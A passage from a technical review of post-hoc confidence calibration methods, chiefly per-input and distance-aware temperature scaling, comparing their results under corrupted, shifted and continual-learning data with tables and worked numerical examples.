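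This score enters the tanh formula given earlier, *T*(*x*) = *T* · (1 + γ · tanh(*a* · *u*(*x*))). The fitted weight *a* is negative if sparse regions need a higher temperature. For classification, γ is 0.2, so the temperature stays within 20% of *T*.

These detectors compute the confidence for each class as 1/(1 + exp(−*z*/*T*)), where *z* is now the logit. For a logit of 3 and a base temperature of 1.5, the confidence is 0.88, and density can move it only within the range 0.84 to 0.92.

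Widening the range made little difference. For the camera-based detector with a separate temperature per class, values of γ from 0.1 to 0.4 gave errors between 9.7% and 9.9% on corrupted data. On familiar data, they all gave higher errors (5.7% to 5.9%) than the same temperatures without density (5.3%). The tight bound therefore doesn't explain the modest gains.

### Class against density

Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted each calibrator both for all objects together and separately for each class, with and without density in each case. The error is an ECE for detections, which compares confidence with the share of detections within two metres of a matching real object. The figures are percentages, averaged over corruptions such as snow, fog and motion blur. Platt scaling is temperature scaling with an added offset.

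| Detector and calibrator | One for all classes | One for all, with density | One per class | One per class, with density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, temperature | 12.27 | 11.38 | 10.27 | 9.66 |
| Camera, Platt scaling | 12.15 | 11.40 | 7.99 | 7.77 |
| Camera, isotonic | 11.97 | 10.80 | 7.45 | 7.21 |
| Laser, temperature | 15.76 | 15.26 | 13.36 | 13.02 |
| Laser, Platt scaling | 15.81 | 15.37 | 7.04 | 6.78 |
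| Laser, isotonic | 15.69 | 9.97 | 7.08 | 6.90 |

Conditioning on class helped more than conditioning on density in every row. For the camera-based detector calibrated with a temperature, conditioning on class lowered the error by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for density. Adding density to per-class calibrators lowered the error further, but never by more than 0.6 points.

However, the error measure favours calibrating by class. Beemelmanns and colleagues compute the error separately for each class and then average, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Overconfidence on bicycles can't cancel underconfidence on cars, and both errors count against a calibrator fitted for all classes at once. A measure that grouped detections by density, as PIECE groups images by proximity, would likewise favour calibrating by density. The per-class calibrator also has more freedom, because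 it has ten temperatures rather than the two numbers *T* and *a*.

Even so, class is a sensible variable for this task. Guo and colleagues gained almost nothing from a separate factor for each label, but the driving data are very unbalanced, and cars and traffic cones are not equally easy to detect. A detector can be overconfident on one class and roughly calibrated on another for reasons unrelated to novelty.

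Density may also have helped partly by providing information about class. In the last row of the table, density cut the error from 15.69% to 9.97% when one calibrator served all classes, but only from 7.08% to 6.90% when each class had its own. On familiar data, density cut the error from 9.90% to 5.22% with one calibrator, but only from 1.87% to 1.84% with one per class. The familiar data had no corruption to detect, so density must have been separating objects by something else, probably class.

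The gains on corrupted data were also uneven. With a temperature per class, two-thirds of density's average gain for the camera-based detector came from darkness, where the error fell from 11.2% to 9.1%. With Platt scaling, density helped in the dark but slightly increased the error in snow, fog, motion blur and excessive brightness. So the average improvement doesn't show that density helps with corruptions in general.

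The test on a new city gave more consistent results. Adding density to calibrators fitted per class in Boston lowered the error in Singapore from 6.3% to 5.8% for Platt scaling and from 5.1% to 3.6% for isotonic regression, and it also gave the smaller gain for temperature scaling. But switching from temperature scaling to isotonic regression without density reduced the error from 8.5% to 5.1%.

Beemelmanns and colleagues also used density to correct the detector's stated uncertainty about each object's position, size and orientation. They measured error as the gap between how often the stated ranges contain the true value and how often they should. On familiar data, with one correction for all classes, using density slightly increased the camera-based detector's error for position (4.03% to 4.06%), size (5.11% to 5.24%) and orientation (9.66% to 9.71%). Under corruption, the error for size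 rose more, from 6.05% to 6.91%.

For the laser-based detector with separate corrections per class, the error for position fell from 5.3% to 4.0% on corrupted data. The error rose only under a corruption that misaligns the sensor data in space, from 7.6% to 8.9%. A misplaced car may still look like an ordinary car in feature space, in which case its density does not indicate that its position is wrong.

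Class and distance can also be combined by giving each class its own proximity. CLIP is a network that matches images with written labels, so users can add labels it was never tuned on. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024) computes a proximity for each label from its text features, and finds that after tuning, labels with low proximity get higher confidence and larger calibration errors. Its correction raises the temperature, which shrinks the logits, when the predicted label has low proximity. The temperature depends on the label and not the image, so two images with the same predicted label get the same correction, even if one is much more unusual.

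### Distance to the latest task

In continual learning, a network learns new classes in successive batches, called tasks, and tends to forget the old ones. For example, a hospital might first train a network on common skin lesions and later add rare ones. Serra and Buettner found that such networks are much more confident on the latest task than on earlier ones. They also fitted an ideal temperature for each task on that task's validation data. This temperature varied among the earlier tasks and was lower for the most recent ones.

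Their method, Distance-Aware Temperature Scaling (DATS), keeps a buffer of labelled validation images from every task so far. For each class it averages the features just before the last layer, which gives a prototype. The distance of a class is one minus the cosine similarity between its prototype and the nearest prototype in the latest task. DATS rescales these distances to run from 0 to 1 and sets

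*T* = *T*₀ + *w* · *d*,

choosing *T*₀ and *w* to minimise the Brier score on the buffer. Classes in the latest task have a distance of about 0, so they get the temperature *T*₀.

At test time, the method isn't given the task that the images come from. It assigns each image in a test set to the class with the nearest prototype, keeps the most frequent classes until they cover 60% of the images, and averages the distances of those classes. It uses this average to set one temperature for the whole test set. If *T*₀ is 1.2 and *w* is 1.5, a set from the latest task gets a temperature of 1.2, and a set with an average distance of 0.8 gets 2.4. For the logits (4, 1, 0), confidence is 0.90 at the first temperature and 0.68 at the second.

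The table compares DATS with two methods that use one temperature for all tasks. One fits this temperature on a buffer of examples from every task, and the other on deliberately altered training images. The first four columns of figures give the average ECE over all tasks, in percent. The last two give the change in ECE on the latest task, in percentage points, compared with no correction.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | One temperature, buffer | One temperature, altered images | DATS | Latest task, one temperature (buffer) | Latest task, DATS |
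|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30.8 | 12.2 | 12.3 | 8.8 | +7.7 | −2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.6 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 7.6 | +6.4 | −1.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 38.1 | 14.5 | 10.5 | 11.8 | +7.2 | −2.7 |
| Blood cells | 16.5 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 9.9 | +12.5 | +0.2 |
| Skin lesions | 16.5 | 14.3 | 13.1 | 12.5 | +14.8 | −1.9 |

DATS had the lowest average error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On the two medical datasets, its lead was smaller than the variation between the three runs, and on TinyImageNet the altered images gave lower error. DATS had a clearer advantage on the latest task. A temperature high enough for partly forgotten classes is too high for recently learned ones, and using it worsened calibration there on every dataset. DATS mostly avoided this. NLL changed far less than ECE, for example from 1.12 to 1.08 on CIFAR-10.

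These tests were easier than many practical settings because all the images in each test set came from the same task, although the method wasn't given the task's identity. If a hospital's network received old and new kinds of lesion in random order, DATS would average their distances and give them all the same temperature. Serra and Buettner acknowledge that the classes DATS selects may represent the current images less well when the data stream changes quickly. Raising the 60% threshold to 80% also increased the average error on CIFAR-10 to 12.5%, about the same as with one temperature.

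The method also may not need a distance. Much of the benefit might come from telling the latest task apart from all the earlier ones, which would take only two temperatures, but Serra and Buettner did not test that. *MT-CC* (2026), a later method for the same setting, also replaces the single temperature with temperatures for several groups.

### Reference points, limits and labels

| | ProCal | Query2Uncertainty | DATS |
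|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from what? | The ten nearest held-out examples | The distribution of correctly detected training objects | The nearest class in the latest task |
| Unit that gets its own correction | Each input | Each detected object | Each test set |
| Limit on the correction | Proximity stays between 0 and 1; the binning version corrects half the gap | The temperature stays within 20% of *T* | Distances stay between 0 and 1 |
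| Labelled data for fitting | 5,000 to 50,000 images, or a fifth of the training text | 40% of the validation scenes | 10% to 50% of each task's validation images |

"Far" means something different in each method. In ProCal, an unusual photograph of a common dog breed counts as far because it has low proximity. In DATS, a typical photograph can be far if the network learned its class long ago, even though that class was in the training data. DATS gives a photograph of something the network was never trained on the distance of the known class it most resembles. It therefore measures how likely the network is to have forgotten a class, and can't detect that an input is new.

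All three methods cap the correction beyond some distance, which prevents absurd temperatures for outliers but gives very distant inputs no more correction than moderately distant ones. The temperatures in Query2Uncertainty and DATS therefore share DAC's weakness when logits grow without limit. ProCal's density-ratio version differs because it does not divide the logits. For an input with confidence near 1 and proximity near 0, it returns roughly the accuracy of the calibration examples closest to that combination. This keeps the confidence below 1 if the network got some of those examples wrong. However, those examples are only the most unusual of the familiar images, and the network may do much worse on a truly unfamiliar one.

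The extra computation is small for most of these methods. For a ViT, ProCal raised the time per image from 5.6 milliseconds to 6.3 with its density-ratio version and 5.7 with its binning version. Results changed little between ordinary and approximate neighbour searches, and using 10 to 50 neighbours worked best. The normalizing flow took 9 milliseconds for a batch of 300 objects. A Gaussian mixture took 0.6 milliseconds and was nearly as accurate. For the camera-based detector, its error was 7.4%, compared with 7.2% for the flow.

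The methods learn from different kinds of labelled data, which affects how to read their results. ProCal and Query2Uncertainty, like DAC, learn from familiar examples and have to extrapolate to sketches, snow or Singapore. DATS has labelled examples of the old classes, which are the inputs that need a higher temperature. Those examples accounted for most of the improvement, as in Li and Hoiem's test with unfamiliar faces in the calibration set. On CIFAR-10, a single temperature fitted on the latest task alone left an average ECE of 27.9%. Adding examples of the old classes reduced it to 12.2%, and also making the temperature depend on distance reduced it to 8.8%.

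## Does a temperature learned freely for each input work as well?

A temperature learned freely for each input sometimes works as well as one tied to distance, but it is less dependable. In some tests it left far less calibration error than a single temperature for all inputs, even on images unlike the training data. In other tests it did worse than no correction, even on data similar to the training data.

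DAC assumes that the temperature should vary with an input's novelty. Several other methods assume only that it should vary between inputs, and fitting determines what it varies with. These methods can still learn to raise the temperature for unfamiliar inputs, but only if the information they use reflects novelty and the calibration set contains evidence that novelty matters.

### Temperatures computed from the logits

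Parameterized temperature scaling, which Tomani and two colleagues proposed in 2022, is the simplest of these methods. A small network takes an input's logits and returns a temperature. If a classifier is overconfident at a confidence of 0.95 but well calibrated at 0.6, the network can learn to lower the higher confidence without changing the other, which no single temperature can do. But because the temperature depends only on the logits, two photographs with the logits (4, 1, 0) always get the same temperature, even if one is much less like the training data.

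Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, use the logits in a way that comes closer to measuring novelty. They compute an energy,

*F*(*x*) = −ln(exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ)),

which researchers had already used to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Energy contains information that confidence lacks. The logits (4, 1, 0) and (14, 11, 10) give the same confidence at any temperature, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but their energies are −4.07 and −14.07.

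To turn energy into a temperature, Kim and Kwon fit one bell curve to the energies of right predictions and another to those of wrong ones. The temperature is

*T*(*x*) = *T*₀ − θ₁ · *P*_right(*F*(*x*)) + θ₂ · *P*_wrong(*F*(*x*)),

where *T*₀ is the ordinary fitted temperature and the two *P*s are the heights of the curves. They choose θ₁ and θ₂ to minimise the squared error of the probabilities. Suppose *T*₀ is 2 and both θs are 5. If the curves have heights of 0.10 (right) and 0.02 (wrong) at the energy of the logits (14, 11, 10), the temperature is 1.6 and the confidence 0.81. If the heights are reversed at the energy of (4, 1, 0), the temperature is 2.4 and the confidence 0.68.

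The energy method's gains on corrupted images were large for small datasets. Averaged over clean images and five levels of corruption, a DenseNet's ECE on CIFAR-10 was 12.9% without correction, 9.3% with one temperature and 4.5% with the energy method. On ImageNet the three figures were 7.0%, 5.5% and 4.9%. The energy method also beat the best combination with DAC on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (6.0% against 8.5%) and did about equally well on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Adding DAC to the energy method lowered ECE on CIFAR-100 from 11.9% to 9.0% but raised it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

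However, Kim and Kwon fitted their method on a mixture of familiar images and pictures of house numbers or textures, on which every prediction is wrong. They added 100 of these pictures for CIFAR-10, 400 for CIFAR-100 and 3,500 for ImageNet. A network with 94% accuracy makes 300 mistakes on their 5,000 CIFAR-10 validation images, so even 100 extra pictures increase the number of mistakes by a third. A single temperature fitted on the same mixture would also have risen, so without that comparison it is unclear how much of the gain came from energy.

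The formula also doesn't prevent overconfidence at extreme energies, because both bell curves fall to zero there and the temperature returns to its ordinary value, *T*₀. An input with enormous logits, of the kind Hein and colleagues studied, would still get a confidence close to 1.

### Temperatures from prediction sets

The temperature can vary between inputs without a second network. In *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, Kazantsev, Moulines and colleagues (2025) derive each input's temperature from conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels instead of just one. An engineer chooses how often the set should contain the true label, say 90% of the time. The calibration examples then determine a cutoff, and the set for a new input contains every label whose probability reaches it. If the calibration examples and the new inputs come from the same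 distribution, the sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average.

The method then searches for the temperature at which the labels in the set have a total probability of 0.9. For example, the logits (4, 1, 0) give probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. If the cutoff is 0.03, the set contains the first two labels. Their total falls to 0.9 at a temperature of 2, which lowers the confidence to 0.74. If the cutoff is 0.10, the set contains only the first label, and a temperature of about 1.18 brings its probability down to 0.9.

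Every input with a one-label set therefore gets the same confidence, 0.9, as long as the required temperature is within the allowed range, so the method no longer distinguishes between the network's clearest predictions. This seems to have done little harm in practice. On CIFAR-100, the Brier score was 0.382 with either the conformal temperatures or a single temperature, though ECE was higher with the conformal temperatures (4.3% against 2.9%).

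On iNaturalist photographs of 10,000 species, the conformal temperatures had a lower ECE than a single temperature (7.5% against 13.2%). This comparison may overstate the gain, because the single temperature's ECE had a standard deviation of 8.4 percentage points over ten random splits of the data. One number fitted to thousands of images should barely change between splits, so some of those fits probably failed. The single temperature had a slightly better NLL (1.29 against 1.38).

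### Temperatures that use more than the logits

A method needs information beyond the logits to treat two inputs with the same logits differently. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) take it from the network's features in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*. They train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses the features into fewer numbers and then reconstructs them. Each class has its own bell-shaped distribution in the compressed space. For a new input, the method computes how probable the input's position in that space is under each class's distribution, and a small network turns those values into a temperature.

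This is close to a novelty score, because typical images lie near the centre of their class and unusual ones near the edge. Joy and colleagues found that misclassified images tended to lie far from the centre. Unlike DAC, however, the method does not require the temperature to rise towards the edge.

They train both parts together, adding the NLL of the scaled probabilities to the autoencoder's own loss. They must use examples the classifier did not train on. For a single correct prediction, the best temperature is close to zero, and for a wrong one it is usually very high. A classifier gets nearly all its training examples right, so a temperature network trained on them would learn to output low temperatures everywhere.

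The table gives ECE in percent.

| Network | Test images | Uncorrected | One temperature | Sample-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 2.15 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10, corrupted | 15.70 | 12.19 | 12.03 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 3.75 | 1.41 | 1.13 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | 18.48 | 12.72 | 10.86 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-100 | 5.76 | 3.76 | 2.95 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-100, corrupted | 18.63 | 12.28 | 12.17 |

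On clean images, the sample-dependent temperature removed about a fifth of the calibration error that remained with a single temperature. On corrupted images, it removed only about 1% for the WideResNets. The reduction was larger for the ResNet-50, but no larger than the variation between training runs. So the method helped least on the most unfamiliar inputs, even though its score resembles a novelty score.

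The results were better in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) tested local temperature scaling, in which a small network predicts a temperature for each pixel from the image and the logits. They calibrated on daytime scenes from European cities in mostly good weather, then tested on scenes from India and on scenes with fog, rain, snow or darkness, where calibration error was far higher.

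A single temperature worked best on the European scenes but helped little elsewhere. Local temperatures gave the lowest error on the unfamiliar scenes and helped most in bad weather and darkness. For some networks, they did better there than a single temperature fitted on images from those same conditions. The small network learned to give unfamiliar scenes higher temperatures even though it was trained only on familiar ones.

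De Jorge and colleagues also tried giving the small network only the image or only the logits. The logits mattered more on familiar scenes, and the image on unfamiliar ones. This supports using information beyond the logits when the data shift, although the image is not a measure of distance.

A third method in their comparison sorted the calibration images into 16 clusters by their features and fitted a temperature for each cluster. A new image took the temperature of the nearest cluster. Unfamiliar scenes tended to fall in clusters with higher temperatures, but calibration improved little. Every cluster consisted of familiar scenes, so an unfamiliar scene could not get a temperature higher than the highest one fitted to familiar scenes.

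### When flexibility backfires

The strongest evidence against freely learned temperatures comes from Xiong and colleagues' tests of ProCal. Their baselines included parameterized temperature scaling and a version of it that also used information about nearest neighbours. The table gives ECE in percent.

| Test data | Uncorrected | One temperature | Parameterized | Parameterized, with neighbours |
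|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 4.85 | 2.03 | 4.86 | 2.97 |
| ImageNet with few images for many classes | 7.49 | 2.20 | 5.00 | 9.19 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 8.72 | 5.12 | 2.22 | 4.41 |
| ImageNet, MLP-Mixer | 10.94 | 5.19 | 5.77 | 6.66 |
| Questions sorted by topic | 4.56 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| MultiNLI Match (familiar text) | 2.39 | 1.68 | 9.28 | 11.94 |
| MultiNLI Mismatch (other kinds of text) | 2.47 | 1.70 | 7.53 | 10.14 |
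| Sketches | 3.91 | 7.60 | 1.62 | 3.14 |

On iNaturalist, the parameterized temperature did no better than no correction, while a single temperature for all inputs more than halved the calibration error. On MultiNLI Mismatch, the parameterized temperature tripled the error, and adding neighbour information raised it further.

Distribution shift can't be the main reason for the MultiNLI failure, because the error was even higher on familiar text. And the parameterized temperature did best relative to a single temperature on the sketches, the largest shift in the table.

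The usual explanation for such failures is the trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is error from a method being too simple to fit the true pattern, and variance is error from fitting chance features of the calibration set. A single temperature has high bias and very low variance, while a network that predicts a temperature for each input has low bias and high variance.

An artificial example shows how the balance depends on the amount of data. Suppose a classifier gives every input a confidence of 0.8. The inputs fall into ten equal groups, whose accuracies average 75% and differ from that average by about five percentage points. We could replace each confidence with either the overall accuracy on the calibration set or the accuracy of the input's own group in that set.

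| Calibration examples | Typical error, one value for all | Typical error, one value per group |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.058 | 0.096 |
| 670 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 5,000 | 0.050 | 0.019 |

With 200 examples, each group has only 20, and chance errors outweigh the real differences between groups. With 5,000 examples, the separate values are much better.

A test of the sample-dependent method by Kazantsev and colleagues fits this pattern. On CIFAR-100, the method raised ECE from 14.2% to 15.0%, while a single temperature lowered it to 2.9%. The sample-dependent method also nearly doubled NLL, from 1.29 to 2.37, which suggests that it gave some wrong predictions very low temperatures. The calibration set was a fifth of the held-out images. If those were the standard 10,000 test images, the autoencoder learned each class's distribution from about 20 images.

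The conformal method did not fail in this way, although its temperature also varies with every input. It estimates only one number from the calibration set, the cutoff for the prediction sets, so it has little variance. A method's tendency to overfit depends on how much it has to learn from the calibration set, which need not grow with the number of different temperatures it produces.

A shortage of data explains the MultiNLI results less well. The calibration set was a fifth of the training text, or tens of thousands of sentence pairs, and the classifier has only three labels. A small network should not overfit that much data so badly. Poor optimisation or an unsuitable loss could also produce such errors, so these results are weaker evidence against flexible temperatures in general than they appear.

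Flexible methods did well in de Jorge and colleagues' tests, perhaps because segmentation supplies so many labels. One street scene has about two million labelled pixels. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, but a set of such images still contains many separate objects and surfaces.

### Does distance add anything to a flexible temperature?

A flexible method does not necessarily benefit from information about distance. In the table above, adding nearest-neighbour information to the parameterized temperature reduced the error on iNaturalist but raised it in the other seven rows.

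ProCal used proximity more successfully when added to the same parameterized temperature. On sketches, it lowered PIECE from 3.89% to 2.74% and left ECE almost unchanged (1.62% to 1.60%). Adding ProCal to multi-isotonic regression, another flexible method, also lowered PIECE but raised ECE.

The difference probably comes from how the methods restrict the use of distance. ProCal estimates accuracy from two numbers, confidence and proximity. DAC allows the temperature only to rise with distance. A general-purpose network has to learn the direction of the effect from the calibration set, and beyond the range of that set, the temperature it predicts may rise or fall with distance. If overconfidence does grow with distance, building in that assumption reduces variance with little downside. If the assumption is wrong for a particular network, a freely learned temperature could do better.

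### What a large benchmark finds

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of calibrators in nearly 2,000 experiments on images and tabular data. It ranked the methods by win rate, the share of other methods that each one beat, based on improvement in the Brier score.

In their tests on six image datasets, structured matrix scaling came first, with a win rate of almost 95%, despite having as many parameters as ordinary matrix scaling. Ordinary matrix scaling, which had overfitted in Guo and colleagues' tests, barely improved on a single temperature. Dirichlet calibration, a version that penalises large off-diagonal entries in the matrix, did no better. Structured matrix scaling penalises different groups of parameters separately, and the strength of each penalty depends on the number of classes and calibration examples.

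General-purpose learning methods also improved when Berta and colleagues restricted them. They used CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as a calibrator for two-label problems. It did better with shallower trees, and better again when the corrected probability also had to rise with the original one. Like DAC's rule about distance, that requirement prevents the calibrator from fitting patterns that are probably noise.

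Berta and colleagues left out structured matrix scaling on ImageNet because, with 1,000 classes, it would have had about a million parameters and taken too long to fit. Ensemble temperature scaling, which has only a few parameters, performed best in almost every comparison there.

The rankings depended heavily on the choice of measure. On one collection of two-label problems, a form of histogram binning reduced ECE more than any other calibrator but had the worst Brier score. Most of the evidence for per-input temperatures is reported in ECE, so some of those methods might rank differently in a benchmark that also uses other measures.

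The benchmark does not show whether temperature should depend on novelty, because it has no test sets with deliberate distribution shifts and its calibrators use only the network's predicted probabilities. Berta and colleagues point out that such calibrators can't add information about the true label, so any improvement in the Brier score must come from better calibration. Distances in feature space can add information, so a calibrator that uses them could also improve how well the probabilities separate right predictions from wrong ones.

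### Per-input temperatures for language models

The text results in the table come from RoBERTa, a language model that Xiong and colleagues trained to choose between a few labels. A model that writes text chooses each word or word fragment from a vocabulary that can contain 100,000 entries. With a vocabulary of that size, matrix scaling would need ten billion parameters. Berta and colleagues leave language models to future work and note that only a few calibrators can handle so many classes.

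Predicting a temperature remains practical at that scale because the output is one number, whatever the size of the vocabulary. But calibrating the next word differs from calibrating an answer, because several wordings can express the same correct answer. A model can therefore be correct to spread probability across several next words and still get the fact right.

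## Is it better to change the calibration data than the calibrator?

For a single network, changing the calibration data has usually helped more than changing the calibrator. In the largest test on natural shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues added unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, and calibration under shift improved with every calibrator they used. When all the calibrators were fitted with those pictures, none did significantly better than scaling with a single temperature. Adding the pictures often made calibration worse on familiar images, and the improvement under shift did not extend to ensembles.

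### Harder calibration images

A temperature fitted on familiar inputs can only correct for the mistakes a network makes on those inputs. *Post Hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (Tomani, Gruber and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by perturbing the calibration images, for instance with noise, before fitting an ordinary calibrator. A noisy photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the original labels can be reused. The network is usually more overconfident on the noisy images, which raises the fitted temperature. The paper reports substantially better calibration under shift for a wide range of networks and image collections.

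Changing the calibration data in this way makes calibration worse on clean images, because one temperature can't suit both kinds of image. In the earlier artificial example, the network is right on 90% of familiar inputs and 70% of unfamiliar ones, and the best temperature for an equal mix leaves its confidence on familiar inputs 0.1 too low.

Roschewitz and colleagues point out that the perturbations also have to resemble the shifts that come later. Adding noise may imitate images from a cheap camera well, but it is a poor substitute for images of an unseen breed of dog.

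Consistency-guided scaling, a later method, compares a network's predictions for images that have the same content but differ in style, such as colour and texture. It uses inconsistencies between the predictions to guide the choice of temperature. It has much the same weakness, since the style differences it learns from may not be the ones that occur when the network is in use.

### Several labelled domains

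An engineer can vary the calibration data by drawing it from several real sources instead of adding artificial noise. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* proposes calibrating on several domains, where a domain is the data from one source, such as one hospital. Its reasoning is that a more varied calibration set is likely to be closer to the data the network later receives. The engineer needs no data from the place where the network will be used.

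One temperature for the whole pool is still a compromise between the domains. Multi-domain temperature scaling, introduced in 2022, instead fits a separate temperature for each domain and then fits a regression that predicts the temperature from an input's features. Suppose three hospitals need temperatures of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.4. An X-ray from a fourth hospital, with features halfway between those of the second and the third, would get a temperature of about 2.0.

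This is *T*(*x*) again, so the method changes both the data and the calibrator. Unlike DAC, which extends a straight line fitted on familiar images, it learns how much correction shifted data need from labelled examples. Li and Hoiem's novelty weighting succeeded in only one run, after they had similarly put unfamiliar faces into the calibration set. The method requires several labelled domains that reliably capture the later shifts, and Roschewitz and colleagues call this "a highly impractical assumption".

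### Eight natural shifts, with the same pictures for every calibrator

Kim and Kwon's tests did not show whether their energy-based temperature improved calibration because it used the energy or because its calibration set included extra pictures that match none of the network's labels. Roschewitz and colleagues settled this by adding the same pictures to the calibration sets of the competing methods.

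Roschewitz and colleagues worked with 420 models. They trained some from scratch, using six network designs, and fine-tuned other networks that were already pretrained. Half of the eight tasks used medical images. The table gives the range of ECE, in percent, over five combinations of calibrator and calibration data, each with and without DAC. The ranges are approximate because they plot these results without listing the numbers. The last column marks the datasets on which they saw a trade-off between familiar and shifted images.

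| Dataset and task | What changes | ECE, familiar | ECE, shifted | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living17: 17 kinds of animal | Subtypes within each label | 3–5 | 16–24 | Yes |
| Entity30: 30 broad classes | Subtypes within each label | 2–6 | 10–18 | Yes |
| CameLyon: tissue slides | Hospital and staining | 0–8 | 4–10 | Yes |
| CXR: chest X-rays | Scanner and patients | 2–6 | 8–18 | Yes |
| RETINA: diabetic eye disease | Equipment and country | 5–15 | 11–15 | Yes |
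| EMBED: breast density | Scanner | 3–10 | 4–7 | Not noted |
| iCam: animals in the wild | Location | 4–12 | 8–16 | Not noted |
| DomainNet: 345 kinds of object | Photographs to drawings and paintings | 5–15 | 15–40 | Not noted |

The extra pictures came from a public collection of textures and amounted to about 10% of the calibration set, or roughly 660 pictures for Living17 and 4,300 for the mammograms in EMBED. No label fits a texture, so Roschewitz and colleagues gave each one a target of 1/*K* for each of the *K* labels. They then fitted the temperature as usual, by minimizing NLL on the combined set.

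In the artificial example, suppose we add 100 textures with the same logits to 1,000 familiar inputs. The best confidence for the combined set is (900 + 50)/1,100, or 0.864, so the temperature rises from 1.82 to 2.17. The NLL rises only from 0.325 to 0.331 on familiar inputs and falls from 0.765 to 0.700 on unfamiliar ones. With 1,000 textures, the temperature would reach 4.72, which happens to be exactly right for the unfamiliar inputs but leaves confidence on familiar ones 0.2 too low.

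Calibrators fitted with textures gave the best results under shift on all eight datasets, by both ECE and Brier score. Of these, a single temperature was the most consistent, and it did at least as well as the energy method. The comparison is fair because both methods used the same pictures, networks and shifts. In the statistical test, calibrators fitted with textures differed significantly from those fitted without, but not from one another. The test could have missed a small difference among those fitted with textures, since it used fewer than 50 pairings of network design and dataset, many of which shared a design or a dataset.

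A single temperature applies equally to usual and unusual inputs, so pictures of textures can help a network that reads mammograms only by lowering its confidence everywhere. The method therefore raises the global temperature, which Li and Hoiem had also found useful, and adds a rule for how far to raise it. The rule doesn't depend on how badly the network does under the real shift, so a good result is partly luck. Roschewitz and colleagues tried texture sets of 2%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the size of the calibration set and chose 10% after seeing results on the shifted images, which an engineer couldn't do before deployment. Still, they used the same value for all eight datasets, which leaves little room for overfitting.

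Calibration on familiar images can get considerably worse. On the eye-disease data, the choice of method changed ECE by about ten percentage points on familiar images but only about four under shift, so a poor choice can raise ECE on familiar images by more than any choice lowers it on shifted ones.

### DAC on natural shifts

The same study independently tested DAC, whose developers had reported lower ECE on corrupted images in nearly every pairing. Under natural shifts, adding DAC improved calibration substantially on the mammograms, had little effect on Living17, Entity30 and the chest X-rays, and worsened calibration on the tissue slides with two of the calibrators. The gain on the mammograms was still small in absolute terms, because every result on the shifted mammograms lay between about 4% and 7%.

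DAC uses early layers, so it should do best where a shift alters colour and fine texture. The mammograms fit that pattern, but the tissue slides do not, even though their staining changes. Living17 and Entity30 are the closest to Li and Hoiem's tasks with unseen breeds, and there the distances made almost no difference. These comparisons are fair to DAC because each tests the same calibrator with and without DAC on the same shifts.

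### Changing the training loss

An engineer can also discourage overconfidence during training. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the true label with a slightly lower number and spreads the rest over all the labels. Entropy regularisation favours less concentrated probabilities. Roschewitz and colleagues found that combining the two worked more consistently than using either alone. The combination gave the lowest uncorrected ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets and halved it on Living17 and Entity30.

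With a calibrator applied after training, though, no training loss consistently beat the ordinary one. The combined loss also tended to worsen calibration on familiar images. It therefore mainly suits people who can't apply a calibrator after training.

### Ensembles need the opposite treatment

Li and Hoiem's ensemble of calibrated networks did better than both kinds of temperature scaling on unfamiliar images, provided no such images were used for tuning. Roschewitz and colleagues confirmed on natural shifts that ensembles are better calibrated than their members, using groups of three networks drawn at random from their collection. An ensemble of three takes about three times as much computation as a single network, so this comparison doesn't hold computation equal.

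For ensembles, however, the textures often made calibration under shift worse, notably on the eye images, the mammograms and the tissue slides. They did even more harm on familiar images. This is probably because averaging already lowers confidence where the members disagree. Suppose three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.70. If adding the textures doubles each network's temperature, the probabilities become 0.75, 0.67 and 0.45, and the average drops to 0.62. If the ensemble is right 70% of the time on such inputs, the original average was correct and the new one is too low.

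Calibrating each network before averaging gave better results under shift, while calibrating the average gave better results on familiar images. Averaging lowers confidence, and the ensemble tends to be underconfident on familiar images, where its members mostly agree. A temperature fitted to the average probably offsets some of this by sharpening the predictions, but the same sharpening applies to unfamiliar images, where the lower confidence was useful.

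### Satellite images under cloud

A study of satellite images shows how little temperature scaling can help when the calibration data don't reflect the shift. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took 15 pretrained image networks and one untrained baseline, left all 16 unchanged and trained a small output layer on top of each for four classification tasks. They fitted the temperature on 400 clean images per task, then covered the test images with synthetic cloud at five levels of severity.

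At the middle level, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34. Temperature scaling raised ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the eight networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. The networks' average ECE on clean images was already below 0.04, so the fit had little to correct and most temperatures presumably stayed close to 1.

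Some networks did worse than that. Swin-Tiny had the lowest ECE under moderate cloud, 0.09, and temperature scaling raised it by 0.069. On clean images it had been the worst calibrated of the 16, quite possibly because it was underconfident there. If so, a temperature below 1 would have corrected its confidence on clean images but removed the underconfidence that kept it from being overconfident under cloud.

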